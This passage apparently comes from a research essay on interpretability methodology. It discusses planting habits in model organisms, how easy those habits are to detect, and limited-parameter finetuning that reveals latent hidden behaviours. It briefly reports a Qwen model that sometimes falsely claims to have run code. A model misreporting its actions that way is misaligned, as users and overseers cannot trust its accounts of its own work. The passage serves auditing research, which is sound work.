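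Mixing in unrelated data is not a dependable solution, though. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in 61 small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits were still much easier to find in some models than in others. One tool they used was an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In eight comparisons with this tool, mixing made the habit clearly harder to find in two cases, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

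Habits were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also generally harder to find when a student model learned them from the first model's answers. The same tool identified the habit 16.3% of the time in student models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

Planting can also make a habit harder to find by damaging the model, so a planted habit isn't always easier to find than a natural one. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. The models whose ability improved most also tended to show the largest gains from the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into predictions of the next word.

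If planting made both methods equally accurate on every case, it would mostly hide the difference between them. More seriously, planting may change how their errors are related. A strong trace of the planted topic could lead both methods to the same answer, and natural behaviours might leave no such trace. The experiment should therefore plant each habit with several recipes, at matched strength, and check whether agreement is worth about the same under each. If it is worth much less when the habit is part of the original training, researchers shouldn't apply the average across recipes to natural behaviours. They could also add a smaller set of natural behaviours with causes already established by retraining, though these will tend to be the easier cases.

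### Models too large to retrain

For the largest models, researchers can't afford 20 training runs per candidate. They can instead repeat only the last stage of training, as Goodfire did with preference data, or restart from a saved checkpoint and leave out the documents from that point on. Both tests miss anything the model learned earlier. Researchers could also run the full experiment on small models from the same family and check a few predictions on the large one, but an error rate measured in small models may not hold at a larger size.

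Another partial test relies on the possibility that a model relearns a hidden behaviour faster than it learns a new one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on open examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. One was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but never did so on their ordinary test prompts. When they updated 5% of the trainable parameters, this behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached when they updated all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. The fraction must be large enough for the model to relearn hidden behaviours but small enough that it doesn't learn new ones.

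This test shows whether a behaviour is already latent in a model, but not which documents or parts are responsible. It could test a data explanation if two versions of a large model already exist, one trained with the suspected documents and one without. The first should relearn the behaviour faster. To test a circuit, researchers could update only the parameters in the named parts, then compare the result with updating random sets of parameters of the same size. Kane and colleagues didn't try either. A circuit might relearn quickly only because its parts are useful for many tasks, so researchers would also need to run the comparison on behaviours the model has never shown.
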